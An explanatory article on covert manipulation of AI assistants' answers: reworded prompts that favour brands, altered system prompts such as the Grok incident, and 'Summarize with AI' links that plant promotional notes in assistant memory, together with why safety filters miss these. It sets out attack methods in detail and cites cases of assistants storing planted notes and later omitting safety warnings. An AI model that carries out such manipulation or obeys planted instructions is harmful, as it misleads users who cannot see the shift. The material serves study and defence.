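# Subtle manipulation of AI answers, and why safety filters miss it

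## What subtle manipulation is and what safety filters look for

People now ask AI assistants which laptop to buy or which job applicant to interview. These assistants run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Each prediction is partly random, so the same question can get different answers, several of which may be good. Subtle manipulation means deliberately changing how often the assistant favours a brand, person, source or viewpoint while keeping each individual answer acceptable.

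Suppose a thousand people ask an assistant to recommend a laptop. Without interference, it names brand A in 200 of its answers, or 20%. After someone interferes, it names brand A in 250, or 25%. Brand A makes decent laptops, and all the answers are accurate and inoffensive. The interference leads about fifty people to hear about brand A instead of a competitor, and none of them can tell this from the answer they got.

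### The shift and the baseline

The target is whatever the manipulator promotes or disparages, here brand A. The target rate is the share of answers to a given kind of question that favour the target, and the baseline is the behaviour of the same system without the manipulation. The size of the manipulation is the difference between two target rates:

$$\text{shift} = r_{\text{manipulated}} - r_{\text{baseline}} = 0.25 - 0.20 = 0.05$$

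That is five percentage points. For a manipulator who wants to run a brand down, the number is negative.

Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Whisperer*, define a successful attack in nearly the same way. The model must recommend the target more often than at baseline, and users must find nothing odd in the prompt or the answer. Brand A doesn't have to become the most recommended laptop, and a competitor's rate may rise as well. The researchers count any word that points to the brand, so an answer that mentions a MacBook counts for Apple. Because an answer can also mention a product to warn against it, they ran a user study partly to check that mentions are a reasonable proxy for recommendations.

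*Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a further condition. The attacker wants the assistant to support a viewpoint more strongly on relevant questions and to leave its answers to all other questions practically unchanged. In the laptop case, somebody who asks about train times gets the usual reply. The results of a general test of the assistant's quality would therefore look normal, unless the test included a lot of questions about laptops.

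Subtle manipulation is easy to confuse with three related problems. The first is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. The user is the attacker and, as Yang and colleagues point out, does not care how strange the answer looks as long as it contains the forbidden material. In subtle manipulation, the user is normally the victim, and the answer has to pass for the assistant's own judgement.

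A plain falsehood differs from subtle manipulation because one answer is enough to expose it. If the assistant claims that brand A's battery lasts forty hours, a reader can test the claim with a stopwatch. The two can overlap, since some manipulators give the model invented evidence, and some of it can end up in the answer.

Bias can also be unintended. The 20% baseline may itself be unfair, perhaps because brand A advertises heavily and appears often in the model's training text. Measuring against a baseline doesn't settle whether the baseline is fair. It also means that someone who deliberately raises an undeservedly low rate to a fair one has still manipulated the assistant. A routine model update could move brand A from 20% to 25% without anyone intending it, so establishing intent requires evidence of who changed what, in addition to the shift itself.

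The idea predates today's assistants. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) added a backdoor to models that summarise, translate and continue text. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. Earlier backdoors forced a wrong output, such as a false label on a picture. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can choose a flattering one whenever the article mentions a certain name and still do its job. This works only where a task has more than one right output, which rules out tasks such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. The altered models did 20–30% better on the hidden task, for example positive sentiment, and largely kept their scores on ROUGE and BLEU, the standard measures of word overlap with texts written by people, which don't measure slant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the prospect "propaganda-as-a-service",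 and expected that odd outputs about a single name might go unnoticed for a while in a model that produces text in bulk.

### Who can reach the model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker tampered with the model's training. Attackers have more ways to manipulate an assistant today, because the model writes each answer using text from several parties.

The user controls the user prompt, which contains the question, but someone else has often written it. Lin and colleagues describe chatbot services that suggest questions, separate tools that rewrite a user's prompt to improve it, and online libraries of ready-made prompts. Whoever supplies the wording can make it favour a brand without access to the model.

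The operator, the company that runs the assistant, controls the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Users rarely see it. Yang and colleagues list others who can access the system prompt or the text around it. Employees and partners may have permission to edit it. Platforms such as Poe host assistants that outsiders build by giving a commercial model their own system prompt. Resellers who relay requests to a well-known model, to get around regional limits or prices, can insert text into those requests.

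Assistant memory consists of notes that an assistant stores about a user and applies in later conversations. The user nominally controls these notes, but the assistant writes them and may base them on material from a third party. A stored preference for brand A would affect only one person, but it would do so repeatedly.

Retrieved text consists of passages the assistant fetches from the web or a database before answering. Anyone who can publish a page or edit a document that the search finds can control this text. That includes anyone on the open web, and perhaps a few hundred employees for a company's internal knowledge base.

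Developers buy much of their training data, so in practice they don't fully control it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes vendors who hire contractors, sometimes thousands, to work remotely with little supervision. A contractor who slips in slanted examples can easily excuse them, because what makes a good answer is partly a matter of taste. Training data also has the longest reach of the five entry points, because a bias in it can affect every user and pass to other models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

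### The Grok incident of May 2025

The best-known case of manipulation came through the system prompt, and it was not subtle. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up the widely disputed claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

xAI published an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or release the wording. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on, to add checks so that no employee could alter a prompt without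 review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that automated systems do not catch.

In these accounts, users noticed the problem because the replies had nothing to do with their questions, and no filter is credited with the discovery. According to Newsday (2025), people who asked about video games, baseball or the renaming of a streaming service received remarks about attacks on white farmers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about the same subject. She observed that chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept returning to nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and "made a mistake so it was coming up a lot more often" than intended.

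That guess about a mistake is unconfirmed, but it points to what exposed the change, which was that the replies appeared under unrelated posts. VentureBeat found the replies coherent and sometimes nuanced, with statistics on farm murders. If they had appeared only under questions about South Africa, each would have been on topic, and a reader would have needed to know Grok's usual answer to notice any difference. Grok normally never makes such remarks under a photograph of a dog, so a single reply there was enough to reveal the change.

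Somebody at xAI had made a subtler change to the same prompt in February 2025, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An answer that leaves out some sources does not look incomplete. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that X users found the instruction in the system prompt, which xAI let them read, and that the company removed it after they pointed it out.

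The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the prompt of 11 July moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, moved to the left, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers and can serve as an approximate baseline. Forty-one questions is a small sample, but the comparison revealed shifts in both directions that no single reply would have shown.

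The newspaper could do this because it had the old prompts, which is unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts, and finds no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But when xAI blamed a sentence in the system prompt for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison could not find that sentence anywhere in the history of the published versions.

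### What each filter checks

Companies check what goes into their assistants and what comes out, mostly with software. A content filter checks prompts or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It usually relies on a safety classifier, a model that sorts text into listed categories of harm. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which Yang and colleagues (June 2026) call the most widely used lightweight safety model. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the codes of the categories involved.

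The model card that NVIDIA hosts defines fourteen categories. Nine have little to do with laptop recommendations: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and abuse of code interpreters. The other five are closer to what a manipulator might want.

| Category | What an answer must contain | A slanted but accurate answer |
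|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A verifiably false statement likely to injure a living person's reputation | Falls outside: it contains nothing false, and a brand is not a living person |
| Elections | Factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes | Falls outside: praise for one party is not a claim about how to vote |
| Specialized Advice | Financial, medical or legal advice, or a suggestion that something dangerous is safe | Depends on the subject: advice on funds falls inside whichever fund it favours |
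| Hate | Language that demeans or dehumanizes people over characteristics such as race or religion | Falls outside: a polite report can still rank an applicant last |
| Non-Violent Crimes | Help with or encouragement of fraud, theft, hacking and similar offences | Falls outside: the product is lawful |

So no category covers brand preference or one-sidedness. Other commercial filters use shorter lists. Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* starts with violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, with adjustable severity thresholds.

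Operators can extend these lists. Microsoft lets customers train a new category from examples, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to rewrite Llama Guard's categories. An operator could add a category for undue promotion of a brand, which might well help against blatant advertising but would do little in the laptop example. Meta's instructions have the classifier assess only the last message in a conversation, with the rest as context, and its input does not include the answers other users received. An unmanipulated assistant names brand A in one answer out of five. A category strict enough to catch the manipulated assistant's extra mentions would also block the unmanipulated assistant's mentions, because the texts are the same. An answer naming brand A is only 1.25 times as likely to come from the manipulated assistant as from the unmanipulated one. An autorater, a language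 model that scores texts (here for bias), has the same difficulty if it receives answers one at a time.

Toxicity detectors are narrower. They score a text for insults, threats, slurs and other abuse, and some related tools look for demeaning statements about social groups. Chaudhari and colleagues give an example of manipulation that such a score doesn't measure. A customer complains that a glass product shattered and cut their feet. The model's summary keeps a helpful tone throughout. It reports the fault correctly, then adds the manipulator's suggestion to look for a safer alternative at a shop called Gibble.

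Prompt-injection detectors check the input to an AI system. A prompt injection is text from a third party that the system reads as an instruction, such as a line in an email that tells the assistant to forward the user's files. Microsoft sells a detector called Prompt Shields, which scans the user's input for attempts to override the system's rules, such as role-play or encoded text, and scans documents and tool results for hidden instructions. Microsoft defines one of its classes, "Manipulated Content", as *commands* to falsify, hide, manipulate or push specific information. This would cover a hidden order to recommend brand A, but not a web page that praises brand A's keyboard or a suggested question whose wording favours the brand, because neither gives an order. Microsoft's list of scanning points for these attacks does not include the system prompt, where the Grok change took place.

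Microsoft also offers an option that re-encodes outside documents to mark them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. Its stated purpose is again to stop the model from carrying out commands. The model still needs the facts in the document to answer the question, so the option doesn't hinder someone who uses those facts to manipulate the answer.

Perplexity filters check whether text looks like language at all. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or word fragments) $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

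$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores very high, so a filter can set a threshold and reject whatever lies above it. This is useful against jailbreaks in which a program searches for a string of near-random characters that breaks the model's restraint.

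Naming a favoured brand barely changes an answer's perplexity, and choosing a different adjective could change it just as much. Suppose the model gives brand B a probability of 0.4 and brand A 0.2 at the point where the answer names a laptop. In a thirty-token answer, writing A instead of B multiplies the perplexity by $2^{1/30}$, or about 1.02, if the other probabilities stay the same.

Developers use refusal training to make the model itself decline harmful requests and avoid harmful answers. The result is a safety-tuned model. Yang and colleagues observe that this training mainly targets explicit malicious instructions. A person who wants help choosing a laptop has given no such instruction, and a good assistant would help. An instruction to favour a brand is not malicious on its face either. A shop may legitimately tell its own assistant to recommend what it has in stock, and a model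 that refused would be of no use to the shop.

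## Reworded prompts that change which brand is recommended

Lin and colleagues tested how far a service that suggests or improves prompts can push a model's answers towards a certain brand, party or country. In this attack, the service can't change the model or its system prompt, but it can test many wordings beforehand and offer users the one that works best.

The attacker may even be the chatbot company itself, if it rents its model from someone else or finds retraining too expensive. *PARASITE* (2025) examines a related danger, in which a stranger publishes a ready-made system prompt that misleads users only on selected subjects. Even an honest service can pass on bad prompts. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) describes how an outsider could corrupt a program that automatically improves prompts by tampering with its data or the scores that guide it.

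### The trade in suggested questions

Companies already sell influence over which questions users see. Amazon's sponsored prompts, which can open a conversation with its shopping chatbot Rufus, became a paid product in the United States on 25 March 2026. According to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), Amazon enrols existing campaigns automatically, builds the prompts from product pages and campaign data, and charges per click. Amazon Ads' *The new creative advantage* (2026) announced that the prompts would also appear on other companies' websites from July. EMARKETER's *A leaked Amazon pitch deck makes the case for Rufus ads* reports that Walmart has tested sponsored prompts in its assistant, Sparky.

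The business is still small. According to EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon’s AI*, one midsized seller got 88 clicks from Amazon's chat ads, compared with 500,000 from all its Amazon ads over the same period. Amazon also sells these prompts as advertising for a particular product, which is different from secretly biasing a neutral question. But the prompts do show that advertisers will pay to influence what people ask an assistant.

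*Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) works out how a platform could auction sponsored follow-up questions. Someone who asks about running shoes might see a follow-up about trail shoes, because a maker of trail shoes would profit from the click. The researchers, all affiliated with Google Research, warn that letting advertisers steer a conversation requires "utmost care", and they don't claim that policy or regulation would allow it. They note that most popular search engines have policies that keep commercial interests out of suggested searches. The user in their example can see that the suggestion is about trail shoes, whereas the suggested question in the attack that Lin and colleagues studied names no brand and asks for nothing the user didn't want.

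### Why a synonym can change the answer

Replacing one word in a question changes the probabilities of the words in the answer at least slightly. The model has learned from text in which "best" and "finest" appear near different brands, even though a shopper might treat the two words as interchangeable. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the models almost always recommend Netflix when a request for a streaming service includes the word "reliable", which online articles often use to describe Netflix. The researchers couldn't find such a link for every prompt that worked, and say that other causes may be involved.

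Answers to shopping questions are probably easy to sway because the questions give the model so little information. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models ranked products from lists that included ratings, prices and reviews. Over 14,395 trials, those details explained 82.4% of the variation in the rankings and the brand name only 1.2%. The name mattered most for products of middling quality, where the details didn't decide the ranking. Someone who asks a chatbot for a good laptop usually supplies no such details, so the model relies on what it associates with each brand.

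Lin and colleagues wrote their own synonym lists because existing ones offered replacements such as "raw" for "newest". Their list for shopping had 94 words in 36 groups. A single question could have 6,144 versions, too many to collect a large sample of answers for each. The researchers instead calculated how likely the model was to *begin* its answer to each version with the target's name or a related word, and kept the version with the highest probability. This shortcut can miss answers that name the brand later on. It also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. An attacker without them could collect answers to fewer versions and count how often they name the target.

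### How far the target rate moved

The researchers tested six open models: Llama 2, two versions of Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and a very small Qwen. They wrote 524 prompts about 77 kinds of product and 11 social or political topics, such as which country won the space race. For each prompt they collected 1,000 answers from each model and looked for the target in the first 64 tokens, roughly the opening sentences.

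The researchers began with ordinary paraphrases, which ChatGPT wrote and they checked by hand. In the most extreme case, Gemma never mentioned Instant Pot in response to one question about pressure cookers and always mentioned it in response to another. But the questions weren't quite equivalent. The first asked about performance and durability, while the second asked about cooking presets and a digital display, which suit an electric cooker like the Instant Pot. Some of the difference may therefore be an appropriate response to what was asked. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the mention rate of a brand by an average of 3.6 to 18.6 percentage points, and the rate of a social or political answer by 5.9 to 25.2.

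Replacing words with synonyms, at most seven per prompt, keeps the meaning much closer to the original. The largest rise in the target rate was 78.3 percentage points, but the typical rise was far smaller. Among brands that appeared in 0.1% to 50% of answers to the original prompt, the average gain was 0.43 to 2.05 points, depending on the model. For social and political topics, it was 0.26 to 1.68 points. An attacker who needs to promote one brand through one particular question should therefore expect little gain, but an attacker who can choose among many questions can pick those where the method works.

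The method can also make a brand be recommended less often. The average fall was 0.19 to 3.10 points for brands with a recommendation rate of at least 5%, and the largest fall was 98.2 points. The gains grew when the researchers made Gemma's answers less random.

A small average gain may still be profitable. Lin and colleagues compare the cost of finding a prompt with the price of showing an online advertisement once, $0.004 to $0.01, and conclude that at most about three extra mentions would cover it. But they count only one run of the model, and comparing 6,144 versions of a prompt takes 6,144 runs, which at their prices cost between about 37 cents and 74 dollars. With four extra mentions per thousand uses, the cheaper search pays for itself after roughly 20,000 uses and the more expensive one after more than four million. A popular shopping site could easily reach 20,000 uses. The comparison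 also assumes that a passing mention is worth as much as an advertisement.

### What 845 readers noticed

Lin and colleagues recruited 845 adults in the United States to test whether people notice the manipulation and whether it affects them. In this between-subjects study, each participant saw only one prompt and one answer. The researchers used six products and two versions of the prompt for each, which gave twelve groups of about seventy people. Participants imagined that they were shopping with a chatbot that suggests prompts. They read the suggested prompt and then an answer from Gemma or Llama 3, which appeared word by word. The answers varied within each group, and the share that named the target matched the share in the earlier tests.

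Eight of the questions checked whether anything seemed wrong. Participants rated how clear the prompt was, whether they would use it, whether it favoured a brand and whether anything stood out, and they rated the AI's answer on similar questions. Across six products, this gave 48 comparisons between the original and reworded versions, and the ratings were statistically equivalent in 42 of them. This means any difference was probably smaller than a margin the researchers had set, so slight differences may remain. They added these tests after registering their study plan.

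Two of the other six comparisons were inconclusive, and in three, participants preferred the manipulated version. They were more satisfied with the manipulated answer about parcel delivery, more likely to follow it, and more willing to use the manipulated laptop prompt. In the sixth, the manipulated prompt about games consoles scored 0.8 points lower for clarity on a seven-point scale. In a published example for consoles, the method had replaced "diverse" with "dissimilar", which may explain the lower score.

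Three more questions measured the effect on the target brand. The table gives the percentage of participants for the original prompt, then for the reworded one. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Product and model | Would pick the target | Noticed it as recommended | Considered it the top recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television (Gemma) | 25.0 → 57.1 | 33.8 → 80.0 | 35.3 → 82.9 |
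| Parcel delivery (Gemma) | 10.6 → 41.4 | 22.7 → 58.6 | 13.6 → 44.3 |
| Internet provider (Gemma) | 23.9 → 39.1 (n.s.) | 46.2 → 78.2 | 34.3 → 50.7 (n.s.) |
| Investment platform (Llama 3) | 14.1 → 40.3 | 38.0 → 58.4 | 14.1 → 42.9 |
| Games console (Llama 3) | 0.0 → 11.2 | 18.3 → 64.8 | 0.0 → 1.4 (n.s.) |
| Laptop (Llama 3) | 5.3 → 7.1 (n.s.) | 61.3 → 74.3 (n.s.) | 1.3 → 0.0 (n.s.) |

On average, the share of participants who would pick the target rose by about 20 percentage points. This is large, but the researchers had deliberately chosen prompts with the biggest shifts, as an attacker would. An average reworded prompt would have moved the choices much less. Participants also weren't spending their own money and saw only one answer, whereas a real shopper might already prefer a brand or look at other sites.

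The console results show that mentioning a brand doesn't always work as a recommendation. Almost two thirds of participants noticed the target brand, but hardly anyone thought it was the top recommendation and only 11.2% would pick it. Word counts can also mislead when a model gets facts wrong. Gemma sometimes claimed that Google had developed GPT-4, which would count as a mention of Google even though the answer recommends a competitor's model. For televisions, parcel delivery and investment platforms, however, all three measures rose together, so the extra mentions did work as recommendations.

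### Why filters have nothing to flag

An input filter receives a polite shopping question that the user might have written unaided. Comparing it with the original question would reveal little, because the two score close to the maximum on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. An output filter does no better, because the model sometimes names the target brand when given the original wording too.

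### Do newer models react the same way?

The six models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small, with at most eight billion parameters. Lin and colleagues also tried their most successful prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that is also old now, and some worked. A one-word change to a question about petrol stations raised Shell's rate from 10.3% to 57.4% on Gemma, the model they had selected it for, and from 41.7% to 90.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In general, success on one of the Llama 3 versions predicted success on GPT-3.5 Turbo well, with a correlation of 0.86, but most other pairs of open and commercial models had correlations below 0.4. An attacker who can't test prompts on the target model would therefore need some luck in choosing a substitute.

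Larger models may be harder to manipulate. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites research which found that they are comparatively more robust to rewording. But Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, found considerable sensitivity in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search. They compared lists of recommended brands using the Jaccard index, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either:

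$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Asking exactly the same question twice produced brand lists with an average overlap index of 0.50 to 0.61. After a cosmetic change, such as replacing "best" with "top", the index fell to 0.288. For lists of five brands, this means about two in common instead of three or four. Asking the other company's model the same question gave 0.33, so a cosmetic change altered the list about as much as switching models did. When the rewording also narrowed the request, for example to small software firms, the index fell to 0.135, as expected for a different question.

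More reasoning by the model made little difference. Jack and colleagues suggest that the wording affects which web pages the search finds, and that the model then reasons about the brands on those pages. They collected the data on a single day. All four work for the company Unusual, and their paper criticises the tools that other companies sell for tracking brands in AI answers.

This experiment had no attacker. It shows that the list changes with the wording, but not that someone can find a wording that reliably promotes a chosen brand. Search results also change over time, so a wording that works today might not work next month. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for GPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Rewording mainly changed the format and the cited pages, while the brands stayed largely the same. The two studies used different questions and models, and their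 disagreement is unresolved.

Some brands are hard to promote by changing the question. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), six models never named Craftsman when asked only for cordless drill brands. Twenty detailed questions, each describing a plausible buyer and what the drill was for, brought Craftsman into some of the lists, but the effect was limited. Those questions also gave the models far more new information than replacing a word with a synonym would.

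### The proposed countermeasures

Lin and colleagues compare using a stranger's prompt to running code copied from an internet forum, and propose that chatbots and prompt libraries warn users of the risk. They concede that the warnings may have to be intrusive, because users can't see this kind of manipulation themselves. Most suggested prompts are harmless, so people would probably learn to ignore a warning that appears beside every one. A chatbot company that biases its own suggestions also has little reason to warn users about them.

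Another proposal is to make models less sensitive to wording. Existing work mostly checks whether a model still gives the correct answer after the wording changes, but a shopping question has several good answers. The model must also keep responding to differences that matter, such as a request for a pressure cooker with presets.

The researchers also want regular audits of companies that supply prompts. These would need a new measure of bias, since existing ones deal with discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. They would also need a neutral wording as a baseline, and it isn't clear what that would be. Ordinary paraphrases already change how often a brand is recommended, so a company can defend a favourable wording as one reasonable choice. An auditor would have to show that the company's wordings consistently favour the same brand. That is harder with services such as Microsoft's Copilot,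 which adapts its suggestions to each conversation, because the auditor may never see the prompts that other users get.

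## "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory

A note in an assistant's memory can affect every later answer on the same subject, while a reworded question affects only one. On 10 February 2026, security researchers on Microsoft's Defender team reported that businesses were trying to write such notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The researchers named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

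ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep information from one chat to the next, according to Notebookcheck's *AI that remembers*. For *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023), researchers sent 150 messages to an earlier chatbot with long-term memory, each combining a harmless personal remark with a piece of misinformation. The chatbot stored the misinformation from 76% of them.

### From the click to the later answer

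The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which most major assistants allow. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and then remember the company, typically as a trusted source on its subject. According to Microsoft, the prompt runs automatically after the click. The visitor gets the summary they wanted, so they have little reason to look further.

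Microsoft demonstrated this with a fictional productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots in which the assistant saved a note under "Interests" that the user had summarised one of the site's articles and treated the site as a preferred source of productivity advice. The user had summarised the article, but the claim about the preferred source came from the website, and the assistant stored it as a fact about the user.

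The assistant had no obvious way to tell the company's words from the user's. They appeared in the box where the user normally types, and people do ask assistants to remember which sources they like. Microsoft lists preferences and standing instructions among the things memory is meant to store.

Weeks later, the user asks a related question. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief wants to compare cloud providers and has forgotten clicking a button on a provider's blog. Before the model answers, the assistant adds stored notes to the model's input. Some assistants add every note, while others add only those that seem relevant. Here, a note records that the user prefers a certain provider, so the model gives that provider more weight, as it should if the preference were real.

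When the assistant later uses the saved memory in an answer, the web page and the original prompt are no longer in the conversation, so the assistant can't quote them and a content filter has nothing to flag.

### What Microsoft counted

The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found just over 50 distinct prompts that tried to write promotional notes to an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipe sites. All the companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one of them sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained a passage of marketing copy about the product's features.

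These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether any later answer changed. It says only that the effects varied by assistant and over time. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, including one in which a small business puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on a biased assistant's advice.

Because the sample came from email, it leaves out buttons whose links nobody emailed. More than 31 companies are therefore probably doing this, but the sample can't show what share of websites use such buttons.

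### Ready-made tools and the marketers' defence

A company needs little skill to add the buttons. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, promoted a method called CiteMET to publishers losing visitors from search engines. Microsoft traced the prompts to publicly available tools, including a free code package also called CiteMET. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* also names AI Share URL Creator, a website that generates the links. Several companies offer plugins, and hundreds of bloggers have tried them, according to Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*.

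Casey Markee, the consultant to food bloggers who wrote that article, defends the buttons as long as users can see the prompt. He agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive, but he compares a visible prompt, which the user can edit or ignore, to a bookmark. He also points out that the note affects only that user's assistant.

The comparison to a bookmark is limited because a stored note can influence answers when the user isn't thinking about the site, while a bookmark does nothing until its owner opens it. Someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" also hasn't agreed to a stored note, as they would have by clicking "Remember this site". Markee's own example of good practice asks for both a summary and a stored note in one prompt, which is the combination Microsoft warns about. If the prompt runs automatically, the visitor can't edit it first.

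Markee also reports that visits from ChatGPT to one well-known food blog, Leite's Culinaria, rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next, after the blog added AI buttons and written summaries. This doesn't show that memory had any effect, since more people may have been using ChatGPT. The blog's readers clicked the button for ingredient substitutions 5,416 times and the one for summaries 745 times. Markee says there is no evidence that the buttons make AI systems cite a site more often at scale.

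### How well planted notes work

Later experiments measured the steps that follow the click, although none used the buttons. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted notes in the assistant's memory through documents a user had given it. They tried a simple method, a fake user review containing the request, and a text optimised to get notes saved. They then tested whether the notes affected new conversations.

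The table gives percentages for notes about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour, on systems where the model decides what to save. The last column covers only conversations that were related to the note and had the note in the model's context.

| Model | Saved from fake review | Saved from optimised text | Saved from optimised text with outside content marked | Note affected the conversation |
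|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 99.4 | 69.6 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8 | 95.0 | 4.8 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 96.2 | 78.8 | 85 |

The fake review almost never worked on the two GPT models but usually worked on DeepSeek, so a marketer's simple request could succeed on one assistant and fail on another. Promotional notes were among the easiest to plant. The button's text arrives as the user's own message, which gives it an advantage over these documents, but few marketers will have optimised their wording as carefully as the researchers did.

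When a separate model chose which notes to use, it picked the planted one for 90–95% of related questions but only 3–8% of unrelated ones. This helps a manipulator because, unlike Grok's remarks about South Africa, a note about a cloud provider would seldom come up in answers to unrelated questions.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested something very close to what the buttons ask for. He gave six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic a one-line note that the user likes to read a certain publisher, then asked about the 2026 US midterm elections. The note contained no instruction, and the models always chose from the same ten search results. With the note, the models cited the publisher among their first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often, depending on whether the publisher leaned left, right or neither. For a right-leaning publisher, the rate on GPT-6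 Astra rose from 24% to 78%. A note that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable effect.

Hagar wrote the notes into memory himself, so his figures apply only once a note is there. They also describe what a model does for a user who really likes the publisher, and nothing in the answer shows whether the note came from a button or from the user's own preference.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) found that a planted preference affected an assistant's later answers about as much as a real one. A line in a web page asked AI assistants to remember that the user prefers short, simple answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite saved it every time, and 65% of its later answers left out information the user needed for a decision, compared with 64% when the user had really stated that preference. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 24% with the planted preference and 23% with the real one. With neither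 preference in memory, the rates were 16% for Gemini and 7% for DeepSeek.

A stronger line added that the user didn't want warnings. When asked where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain, Gemini then replied only "Under an eave or awning," leaving out the danger of carbon monoxide. Nearly all replies with such omissions gave no sign that something was missing. But GPT-6 Luna saved a preference for brevity in only 13% of cases and never saved the part about warnings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved neither. Cahyono tested five inexpensive models and had each write notes after every session, which commercial assistants may not do.

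### What the defences can stop

Microsoft's posts cover only its own products. In February it said its Copilot assistant's protections include prompt filtering, which detects and blocks known injection patterns. It also said that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. A filter can recognise the stock phrases that the ready-made tools produce, but it can't block every request to remember a source, because users have good reasons to make them.

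A second protection separates the user's instructions from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a strict version, which marked outside text as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. As the table shows, this nearly eliminated planted notes on four of the six models but reduced them much less on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. A refined warning in the system prompt worked better on those two. On Kimi, however, the attack's success rate went back up from 6.2% to 64.6% once the researchers adapted the attack text to that warning.

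The button gets around this separation by putting the company's text in the user's message. To prevent this, an assistant would have to treat a prompt that came through a link as outside text, at least until the user had read and confirmed it.

In June 2026, Microsoft described further checks that run when Copilot writes a memory. Classifiers inspect the content and remove malicious input before Copilot stores anything. A check called Task Adherence compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted. The mismatch is clear if someone asks for a document summary and the assistant starts saving preferences. But a button's prompt contains both requests, so the saved note may appear to be what the user requested. Microsoft gives no success rates for either check.

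Copilot users can also view and delete individual memories or turn memory off, and Microsoft advises deleting any that they don't remember creating. This works well against a note full of advertising copy, but less well against one like that in Microsoft's demonstration, because the user really had summarised the article and might well accept the rest of the note.

Some assistants also use information that users can't inspect in this way. In 2025, Willison complained that ChatGPT's new memory feature drew on his earlier chats and took away the control he'd had when he could browse and delete its notes.

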